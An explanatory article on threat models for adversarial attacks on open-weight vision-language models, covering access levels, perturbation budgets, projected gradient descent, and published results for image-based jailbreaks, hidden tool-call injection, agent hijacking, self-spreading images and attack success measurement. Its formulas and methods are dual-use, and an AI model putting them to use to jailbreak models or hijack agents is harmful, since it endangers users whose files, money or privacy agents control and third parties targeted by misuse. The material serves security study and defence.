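# Threat models for adversarial attacks on open-weight multimodal models

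## What an open-weight multimodal model is and what a threat model states

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave by feeding it an input built for the purpose, corrupting its training data, or altering its weights after release. Security researchers start from a threat model when they study any such attack. A threat model states explicitly what the attacker wants, what the attacker has and can change, and when the attacker acts.

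An attack's success rate means little without a stated threat model. The same model can withstand attackers who can only query it through a web page and fail immediately against attackers who have its weights, and both results would be correct. Publishing the weights gives the first group that access too, which is why threat models matter to the decision whether to publish.

### How a vision-language model handles an image

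Most published attacks concern vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. The projector, usually a very small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece.

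The notation of *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) makes the path explicit. For an image x and a question q:

V = E(x)

Z = P(V)

answer = f([Z ; emb(q)])

Here E is the encoder, and V is the sequence of patch vectors it produces. The projector P converts these to the language model's width, giving Z. The vectors for the words of the question are emb(q). The semicolon means that the two sequences are joined end to end before the language model f processes them.

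In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the image encoder has about 417 million parameters and divides an 896 by 896 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The model averages neighbouring patches to get 256 vectors, which a single linear projection passes to the language model. The image therefore takes up 256 places in the language model's input, but an attacker can adjust about 2.4 million colour values to influence them.

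Much of a VLM comes from existing models. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA, an early open VLM, as the minimal template. LLaVA joins an existing encoder from the widely reused CLIP family to an existing language model, Vicuna. In the first stage of training, its builders trained only the projector, on captioned images, and left the encoder and language model unchanged. An attacker who studies one popular encoder may learn something about every model built on it.

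Two features of this design help attackers. First, the language model has no separate channel for pictures. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL join the context like any other token (a word or piece of a word), so anything an image can be made to resemble, including an instruction, arrives in the same stream as the user's own words. Second, pixel values vary almost continuously, while text comes in separate units. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls the visual input a weak link because someone with the weights can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would shift the answer, while there is no equally smooth way to swap words. The survey also attributes the weakness to the habit of freezing the encoder during later training, which leaves it without safety training of its own. Not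 all developers do this. Alibaba trained all three parts of Qwen2.5-VL together in the second stage, but that stage trained the model to answer questions about images and was not safety training.

Some models turn images directly into tokens, without a projector. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a separate program converts each image or sound recording into a sequence of code numbers, and the language model's vocabulary has extra entries for those numbers. Chameleon, an earlier model, added 8,192 such entries and represents every image with 1,024 tokens, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so an attacker who relies on gradients from the answer back to the pixels needs an approximation. Developers often advertise such models as "native" multimodal, but *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless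 Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) also applies the term to Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 for a different reason, which is that their developers mixed images into training from the beginning.

Image and video generators produce a picture or clip from a text prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. If an attacker gets a generator to produce a forbidden picture, a filter that checks text will not catch it. The distinction between models that read images and models that generate them is also becoming less clear. *LongCat-Next* (2026) presents a single model that uses the same image tokens for both tasks and handles audio in a similar way.

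### From internal use to free download

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven degrees of model openness. In the most closed, outsiders cannot use the model at all (Google's Flamingo). In the next three, people can use the model only through a particular application (Midjourney v7), send it requests from their own software through a programming interface, or API (Claude 4), or also fine-tune it through an API, that is, train it further for their own purposes (GPT-5). In the last three, people can download the weights alone (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1), the weights with data and code under a restrictive licence (BLOOM), or all of these without restrictions on use.

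Most models that people call "open source" are released as weights only. Current VLMs differ in how open they are. DeepSeek offers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp for download under the permissive MIT licence, while the research institute Ai2 released the weights, data and code for its Molmo 3 family in December 2026 (Wiggers, 2026, *Molmo 3*). The two releases are equally useful for computing an adversarial image, which requires only the weights, but Molmo 3 is much more useful to someone looking for flaws in the training data.

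The largest step on this scale comes when the weights leave the developer's machines. Before then, the developer can update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, monitor use, or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) lists in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the developer's safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to versions that users have fine-tuned, stripped of safeguards, compressed, merged with other models, or built into software agents.

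Some control remains after a model's weights are released. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person will find another copy. The developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Customers can gain some control over a model's parameters without downloading them, by using a fine-tuning interface to change the model's behaviour. In that case the altered model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can still withdraw it.

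In a threat model for a hosted model, an analyst can count input filters, account bans and query limits as defenses. If the attacker runs a private copy, only the protections in the weights remain, and the attacker can retrain the weights.

### The parts of a threat model

Authors divide threat models differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by type of system, stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses only goals, knowledge and capabilities. The content of a threat model fits under five headings: aim, access, permitted changes, resources and stage.

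An attacker's aim is the result that counts as success. NIST's taxonomy lists four broad aims for attacks on generative models: disrupting the service, making the model produce wrong or attacker-chosen output, extracting private information, and getting past restrictions on misuse. An attacker with the second aim may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The two require different loss functions, which are the quantities the attacker tries to raise or lower when computing the attack.

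A threat model needs a precise limit on permitted changes, because the problem is trivial if an attacker can simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog to change the caption. For images, researchers usually write the altered picture as x + δ and require ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) points out that how δ is measured shapes the attack. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) allows a small change to every pixel; with ε = 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ0 count allows changes of any size to a few pixels. Such a budget represents an attacker who must escape notice. It poorly describes an attacker who can put up a poster, and it does not describe one who does not care whether the image looks odd.

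An attacker's resources are computing power, money, skill, time and the number of queries they can make. Papers on attack methods often leave these out. Zhang argues that developers' risk assessments similarly leave out assumptions about the attacker in general, and proposes setting attributes such as technical sophistication, financial capacity and time horizon in advance.

*ChronoPatch* (2026) specifies an attacker's goal, capabilities and access. The attacker wants a hosted VLM to produce needlessly long answers, which slows the service and raises its costs. The attacker may alter a limited region of the image, as faintly as possible, but not the text prompt or the settings. The attacker sees only the finished responses and can use only their length to guide the attack. The researchers kept to these limits even when they tested open models whose internals they could have used. Access in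 a threat model therefore describes the attacker, and a model with public weights can still be attacked by someone who can only query it over the web, or stand in for another model attacked that way.

### Stages and positions

Attacks can happen during training, when someone corrupts the data or the learning process; during use, when someone gives a finished model a hostile input; or after release, when someone who has the weights changes them. NIST's taxonomy counts only the first two as stages and treats the power to modify a model as an attacker capability. A separate stage is useful for open weights because, after release, the attacker controls everything that happens to their copy and the developer can no longer intervene.

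The attacker's position relative to the victim can vary at any stage. The attacker may be the user, who tries to make the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, in which case any victim is someone else. With a hosted model, the user needs a jailbreak, an input that gets around the refusal. With a downloaded model, the user can also retrain it to stop refusing, and no provider can cut off access by closing an account.

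An outsider, by contrast, has no direct access to the model and instead plants an image or other content that it will later process for a user, who is the victim. The attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) places a sign, poster or everyday object bearing a message where a VLM-equipped system will encounter it. This attacker knows little more than the system's name, cannot query it and does not know what its user will ask. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection because the planted instruction may look innocent. Sun and colleagues therefore place much of this danger at the system level, in the model's links to email, files and the web.

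The supplier acts earlier, by providing data, a component or a complete model that others build on. For example, Vassilev and colleagues note that when an image and text dataset is a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and swap the content before a developer downloads it. Open release also lets more people become suppliers, because anyone who downloads a model can alter it and upload the result for others to use. Since a release gives something different to the user, the outsider and the supplier, its marginal risk (what it adds to the risk from existing models and tools) has to be estimated separately for each.

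### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

An attacker with white-box access has all of the target's weights. An attacker with grey-box access has only part of the target, such as its vision encoder, or a related model, such as the public model on which a company based its private version. An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's inputs and outputs, and sometimes not even those.

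Ye and colleagues define each level as the set of things the attacker knows. The white-box set contains inputs x, outputs y, parameters θ, the architecture and the gradients, which measure how the model's error changes with each number in the calculation. The grey-box set keeps the architecture but drops the parameters and gradients, and the black-box set contains only pairs of inputs and outputs. Other definitions differ, so two papers that both report "white-box" results may have tested quite different attackers. NIST's strict definition of white-box includes the training data, so a person who has downloaded every weight of DeepSeek's vision model but knows nothing of its data would count as grey-box. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses "white-box" more loosely, for an attacker with full access to the vision encoder alone, which Jain and colleagues would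 call grey-box. Requiring the weights but not the training data suits open models better than NIST's definition, because the weights are enough to compute gradients.

Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that full knowledge of a model used to be limited mostly to the team that built it. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tested the value of partial knowledge in an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*. They altered the pictures in memes and counted how often a hate-speech classifier misjudged a meme it had previously judged correctly.

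| What the attacker had | Correct judgements overturned |
|---|---|
| The full model | 98% |
| The training data, to build a similar model | 44% |
| The public component that extracts image features | 45% |
| Only unrelated public image classifiers | 12–17% |
| Nothing (random noise of the same strength) | 5–8% |

These were small classifiers that were right only 60 to 70% of the time on unaltered memes, and the 98% applies to those that learned their own image features. The percentages should not be assumed to hold for current VLMs. The third row still shows that an attacker could overturn nearly half the judgements using a component that anyone could download, without needing the classifier itself.

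Research since then has concentrated on attackers with little access. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mix several levels. Images or video appear in 58 of the works and audio in only 9, so much less is known about attacks through sound. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, and its counts reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ considerably from what attackers do. The counts also understate the role of open weights, because some black-box attacks begin on a model whose weights the attacker can inspect.

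In work that Jain and colleagues describe, for example, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the weights of several vision encoders to compute slightly altered images. They gave those images to Google's Bard, a closed chatbot whose weights they did not have, and Bard described them wrongly. The attack was white-box for the encoders and black-box for Bard.

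## Untargeted and targeted attacks

An attacker who has a model's weights can write the aim as an optimisation problem and let a computer search for an image that solves it. In an untargeted attack, the computer looks for the change that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible:

maximise over δ: L(F(x + δ, q; θ), y_true), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, it looks for the change that makes the attacker's chosen answer as likely as possible:

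minimise over δ: L(F(x + δ, q; θ), y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Jain and colleagues give both problems in a general form, which reduces to this for one image x and one question q. F is the whole model, from pixels to answer, and θ is its weights. The loss L gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to the answer after the comma, which is either the correct one, y_true, or the attacker's choice, y_target. As before, δ is the perturbation and ε is the budget. Developers also lower a loss when they train a model, but they do so by changing θ, whereas the attacker changes only the image.

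### What a target is in free text

If an image classifier has 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any of the 999 wrong ones, and a targeted attack succeeds only when it outputs the one the attacker chose. Checking either result only requires comparing labels. A VLM writes free-form text, so more than one answer can be correct. "A dog on a beach" and "A brown dog runs beside the sea" may both describe the same photograph, so an attacker who makes the first caption unlikely may only push the model towards the second. Someone therefore has to judge whether the new answer is wrong.

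The target is also less definite. It can be a sentence word for word, a meaning in any words, or a property of the answer, such as the needless length that the ChronoPatch attacker wanted. For an exact sentence, the loss adds up over the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on:

L = − Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x + δ, q)

Each term is large when the model gives a low probability to the next target token, given the ones before it. Even if the model gives each of 20 target tokens a 90% probability, sampling from those probabilities produces the whole sentence only about 12% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 82% of the time.

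Jailbreaks need a third objective, which Jain and colleagues write as maximising the probability that the output contains harmful content. Attackers can't list every harmful answer, so they optimise for a proxy and hope the effect generalises. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) used derogatory text about three specific identities as the proxy, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The resulting image weakened the safety training of MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM that usually refused harmful instructions when shown an ordinary picture. Because the proxy can differ from the outcome the attacker wants, researchers have to measure that outcome separately.

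### Aims in order of demand

An untargeted attack has the weakest goal, which is to cause any error at all. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* reports that large multimodal models are generally vulnerable in classification, captioning and question answering, although context in the prompt, such as a question, reduces the effect.

Making a model give a chosen description is harder than an untargeted attack, because the output must have one particular meaning. Making it produce an exact sentence is harder still. In an example from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), a slightly altered picture of pasta with garlic and tomatoes led LLaVA to describe friends gathered around a pizza. The paper used the same method for eight aims, including jailbreaks, privacy breaches and denial of service.

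To trigger a chosen action, the attacker must make the model write a working command in the exact format that some other software accepts. The broadest aim is a single input that unlocks many forbidden requests. The attacker does not know all of these requests in advance, so the usual approach is to lower the average loss over a set of sample requests. Breadth is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a jailbreak has to work for many requests but can succeed with any harmful answer, while a command may have to be right to the last character.

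Who is harmed also depends on the attacker's aim. A false description mainly harms the person who relies on it, such as a shopper whose assistant misreports a price. If a platform uses the model to moderate posts, the victims are the people attacked in the posts it misses. When an agent takes unwanted actions, its user usually loses files, money or privacy, though an agent that sends fraudulent emails also harms the recipients. A jailbreak normally comes from the user and harms a third party, such as the target of a scam, or society at large if the model gives real help with something like a weapon.

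### Images that steer tools and agents

An agent is a model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. The first experiments on steering agents through images used models that are now several generations old, but later researchers built on their methods.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, assumed an innocent user and an outside attacker who had the model's weights. The model, LLaMA Adapter, had to answer the user normally and add a hidden tool call. Their loss had three parts:

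minimise over δ: − log P(y_adv | y, q, x + δ) − λ_r log P(y | q, x + δ) + λ_i ‖δ‖

The first part of the objective rewards the tool call y_adv, and the second rewards the normal reply y. The third penalises visible changes to the image instead of setting a fixed limit on them. λ_r and λ_i weight the second and third parts. The researchers computed attacks on three images for each of five goals and tested them with questions not used to compute them.

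When users asked about the picture, the model wrote the exact call to delete all email 90 to 98% of the time. The range was 0 to 44% for booking a flight and 0 to 10% for leaking the conversation through a web link. Success fell as the required text grew more complicated. These figures favour the attacker because Fu and colleagues kept the best of three runs for each picture, arguing that a real attacker would do the same. They noted that the attack breaks no safety training, since the model is supposed to call tools.

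Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, studied an image that spreads. They simulated agents built on LLaVA-1.5 that chatted in random pairs, and in each pair one agent picked a picture from its album and passed it to the other. The attacker's image had to get itself picked and make both agents write a chosen harmful sentence. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

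where β is the chance that a carrier infects its partner and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, and otherwise the image dies out.

In a run with 256 agents, one initial carrier and a perturbation budget of 8/255, about 89% of the agents had written the sentence by round 16 and over 99% by round 24. In a run with a million agents, nearly all had written it before round 32, but the researchers started that run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. The image also made agents write a harmful function call, although the function itself was only a placeholder. The simulation assumes that agents share pictures freely and run on models the attacker has.

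In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on agents using working copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. The attacker was a seller who could change one product picture, within a perturbation budget of 16/256. The picture took up less than 5% of the page's pixels. The researchers wrote 200 tasks with attacker goals, such as making the agent choose a certain item or misreport its colour, and usually judged success by the final state of the website.

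Many of these agents used a small open model, a captioner, to describe pictures in text for a closed model that made the decisions. Wu and colleagues attacked the captioner. With GPT-4o making the decisions, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, but only 31% of the attacks succeeded. With the older GPT-4V, 67% succeeded. Adding a second model to check the agent's work lowered the 31% success rate to 25% if the attack did not reach the checker, and raised it to 36% if it did. All these rates are for cases where the agent sees the altered picture, because each trial began on the page that contained it.

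The later paper *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on agents that operate a whole computer by looking at screenshots. The attacker controls only a patch of the screen, such as a wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. The agent's software shrinks the screenshot and draws numbered boxes on it before the model sees it, and the patch must not disturb those boxes. The researchers still found patches that worked across user requests and screen layouts they had not prepared for. If the planted action is to share the post, the attack can spread by itself like a computer worm.

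In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds at each step. They placed an altered picture on web pages they controlled and tried to make five open models run harmful terminal commands, such as copying a private key. They tested each model on 120 cases and computed each alteration on the model they were attacking.

| Model | Wrote the target command | Software accepted the action | Computer actually changed |
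|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS looks the most vulnerable in the first column and the safest in the last. The attack was also sensitive to the patch's position. In a separate test, it produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials at the original position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. Every benign task already required the agent to open a terminal, which may have made the attack easier.

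An attack can also work without hidden perturbations. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put visible fake system alerts and instructions into 1,083 recorded tasks and tested nine models, closed and open. This attacker does not need the model's weights, and ε does not apply. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet aimed its click at the attacker's button in 42.58% of cases. The figure rises to 78.95% with the cases in which it accepted the fake instruction but missed the button, or abandoned its task. A model can therefore score well on the narrower measure because it clicks inaccurately. The study did not check whether the clicks had any effect, so its rates are not comparable with the last column of the table above.

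### What counts as success

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a study's success criterion from the judge that applies it, which may be a person, a word search or another model. An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge's verdicts, but readers usually want to know how often attacks meet the criterion. The paper therefore includes the criterion in the threat model, along with the range of requests the attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. Two ASRs are comparable only if all three match and both judges are accurate.

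The simplest judges search for specific text. Some count any answer without a refusal phrase such as "I can't" as a success, which can overcount successes. Others require the attacker's exact text, which can undercount them. Gu and colleagues' exact-match rule counted it as a failure when agents wrote almost the target sentence or added irrelevant words to it. Exact matching makes more sense for tool calls. One of Fu and colleagues' images made the model call the email tool in the correct format 86% of the time, but never with the exact message the attacker wanted.

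When the attacker's target is a specific description, a researcher can convert the output and the target into vectors and count a success if their similarity passes a threshold, such as 0.8. The threshold is arbitrary, and two sentences can share most of their words but differ in the one that matters. Fu and colleagues found that a similarity score differed greatly from human opinion when they checked whether replies still looked normal under attack. For questions about the picture, a standard measure of word overlap fell from 84 to 38, while the share of replies that people found natural fell only from 48% to 37%.

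Language models now do much of the judging. In Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 290 of 300 cases, and most of the disagreements were over whether the attacked model had refused or partly complied. Even a good judge can distort a low success rate. If 5% of attacks really succeed, and a judge catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the failures, the measured rate would be about 14%.

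A further problem for jailbreak studies is that a model can fail to refuse and still not help anyone do harm, for example by rambling or giving wrong instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most of these studies treat refusal as the same thing as safety, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Some studies report the success rate per attempt, and others report the chance of at least one success over several attempts.

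In an invented example, an attacker shows a model an altered image and asks ten times for a letter that would trick a pensioner into sending money. Five judges then each score all ten outputs.

| Output | No refusal phrase | Opens with "Sure, here is" | Similarity to a sample letter above 0.8 | Judge model | Fraud expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: refusal | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3: convincing letter that begins "Sorry to trouble you" | no | no | no | yes | yes |
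| 4–5: description of the picture | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 6–7: "Sure, here is the letter", then gibberish | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 8: "Sure, here is the letter", then a polite letter that asks for nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9: "Sure, here is the letter", then a convincing one | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10: convincing letter with no introduction | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
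| **Success rate** | **70%** | **40%** | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |

The word search misclassifies output 3 as a refusal because it contains "Sorry". The similarity test and the expert both give a success rate of 30%, but they agree on only two successes, outputs 9 and 10. If the study counts a request as broken once any attempt works, all five judges give a success rate of 100%.

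## Attackers with full access to the model: computing adversarial inputs from gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It uses the model's gradients to alter an image in small steps, keeping the total change within the perturbation budget.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker takes the original image x, usually adds a little random noise, and then repeats five steps:

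1. Forward pass: run the model on the current image x_t and the question q.
2. Loss: calculate how improbable the model finds the correct answer.
3. Gradient: work backwards from the loss through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. This gives one number for each colour value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose.
4. Signed step: raise every colour value with a positive gradient by a fixed amount α, and lower every one with a negative gradient by the same amount.
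5. Projection: move any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, write the whole update in one line, which in this notation is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the pixels, sign keeps only the sign of each component, and Π is the projection. This version is untargeted, so it raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

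Suppose one colour value in the original image is 120, the budget is 8/255 and α is 3/255. The value must then stay between 112 and 128. The random noise has moved it to 124. The gradients in this example are invented.

| Step | Value before | Gradient | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | +0.020 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 127 | +0.004 | 130 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | −0.010 | 125 | 125 |

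In step 2 the gradient is only a fifth as large as in step 1, but the value still rises by 3 because the update uses only the gradient's sign. The new value, 130, is over the limit, so the projection returns it to 128. By step 3 all the other pixels have changed too, and a lower value now serves the attacker better. If the original value had been 252, the permitted range would have been 244 to 255, since no colour value can exceed 255.

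The reason for ignoring the size of the gradient lies in the budget. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

where g_i is the gradient for colour value i. If each δ_i may be at most ε in either direction, the sum is largest when every δ_i is ε times the sign of g_i, and it then equals ε Σ_i |g_i|. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient adds something, and an image has millions of colour values. Fox and colleagues trace this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), whose Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step of size ε. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from the starting point, so PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time.

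The software around a model can prevent attackers from computing gradients. Qwen2.5-VL's image preprocessing contains operations that block them, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). The researchers wrote equivalent steps that let gradients through, used them to compute perturbations, and tested the perturbations with the original preprocessing. Memory is another constraint. Fox and colleagues used a GPU with 80 GB of memory to attack models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

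Recent work has reduced the computation needed. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* computes gradients through the vision encoder alone, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four VLMs it attacks. Its targeted loss is the squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered image and for a target picture, such as one of an ambulance, so the attacker doesn't need to know the user's question.

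Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of gradient steps an attack needs in *Beyond Random Starts*. They trained a small network on 50,400 pairs of images to propose a perturbation, which an ordinary gradient attack then refined. Fifty steps from this starting point succeeded 63.4% of the time, against 61.6% for 300 steps from random noise. These are transfer rates, because they computed gradients on three public encoders and measured success on six other VLMs. The saving is in the gradient computation, which a white-box attacker also has to do. The network's proposals alone succeeded 53.4% of the time and took about 1/150 of the computation of the 300-step attack, not counting the computation used to train the network.

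### Why images suit gradients better than text

A gradient can show that a slightly different token vector would raise the loss, but usually no token has that vector. The best-known gradient attack on text, GCG, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on many candidates to see which works best.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, compared the computation used by GCG, a text attack, and by their image attack. GCG tested 512 candidates at every step to improve 20 tokens of text. The image attack adjusted all 1,024 image tokens at every step, using one forward and one backward pass. Successful attacks of either kind took about 100 steps, and the researchers estimated that the image attack used a little over a third as much computation as GCG.

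According to Fox and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that the text attacks of the time often failed against safety-trained models, while small changes to an image could still control those models. Carlini and colleagues attributed the failures to weak attack methods rather than to the safety training. Qi and colleagues' jailbreak image for MiniGPT-4, described earlier, dates from the same year. So does GCG, which gave attackers a much stronger text method, and later comparisons between image and text attacks have to use it or something better.

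Attackers with full access lose part of their advantage against models that turn images into discrete tokens, because gradients can't pass through the step that picks the nearest code. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen code the same, so the gradient is zero. To bypass this step in Chameleon, Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, that lets gradients reach the pixels. One version converts each of the encoder's vectors directly into the form that the language model takes as input. The other predicts a probability for every possible token and gives the language model a mixture of the tokens weighted by those probabilities.

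The team tested the method on 80 harmful requests without limiting how strange the image could look. With the shortcut in place, images from the method's two versions succeeded on 70.0% and 71.3% of requests on the smaller Chameleon model, compared with 63.8% for GCG. With the ordinary tokenizer restored, the image rates fell to 0% and 47.5%. Only the attacker's own copy has the shortcut, so these lower rates are the ones that apply to an attack on somebody else's copy, and both are below GCG's.

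These rates also depended heavily on tuning. The mixture version's success rate fell from 71.3% to 12.9% when the researchers did not spread the probability over more tokens. Success was 13.8% when the image only had to make the model begin with "Sure" rather than with a longer opening that fitted the request. Discrete tokens make the attack harder to set up, but this sensitivity to tuning suggests that an attacker could exceed 47.5%.

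### How open models fare

Fox and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision with untargeted PGD on 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama. But at the largest budgets LLaVA lost many more points than Llama, and the researchers concluded that Llama was more robust in their setup, possibly because of its design and larger training set.

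Some results suggest that the attack was too weak to support that conclusion. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Lucky guesses and a lenient scoring rule may account for part of this. Llama scored 32.4% at 4/255 but 37.4% at 128/255. Every image allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so a thorough search could not do worse with the larger budget. Llama's score on unaltered pictures was also far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own setup.

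Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, searched harder for adversarial images on the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In a stronger test, they attacked several accepted answers to each question, set aside the images on which the model had already failed, and attacked the rest again with more precise arithmetic.

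| Study | Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | PGD, at most 30 steps | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Malik and colleagues | Auto-PGD, 100 steps, one accepted answer | 75.5% | 26.3% |
| Malik and colleagues | Repeated Auto-PGD, several accepted answers | 75.5% | 0% |

The first row uses a larger LLaVA, different questions and a different scoring rule, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. The last two rows use the same model and budget, and the difference between them comes entirely from the search.

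Newer models are vulnerable too. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, without any defence, had a robust accuracy of only 28.7% on captioning and 37.9% on question answering.

Results vary more for targeted attacks. In the encoder-only study, the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time for all four VLMs, at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The targeted attack tried to make each picture pass for another one chosen at random. At the same budget, it succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The paper calls Phi highly robust, but the attack ran for only 50 steps, and a larger budget did not make it more successful on Phi. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted attack on LLaVA for 10,000 steps and success approached 100%, though they tested only 25 pictures, with three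 target captions for each.

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS 2025, a jailbreak contest whose first phase gave 86 teams full access to two open models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B. Teams submitted an image and a text prompt for each of 180 harmful requests. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful and on topic, and a team's score was its average success rate on the two models. The top 20 teams scored between 50.00 and 96.95.

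The leading entries that Ying and colleagues describe relied on diagrams and careful wording, which do not require gradients. Since the contest set no perturbation budget, teams gained nothing by making their images look harmless. The scores therefore reflect how easily these models accept disguised requests more than how well they resist PGD.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

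minimise over θ: average over (x, q, y) of [ maximise over δ: L(F(x + δ, q; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is the white-box attack and the outer problem is ordinary training. Each training step takes more compute because the developer must first run several steps of PGD.

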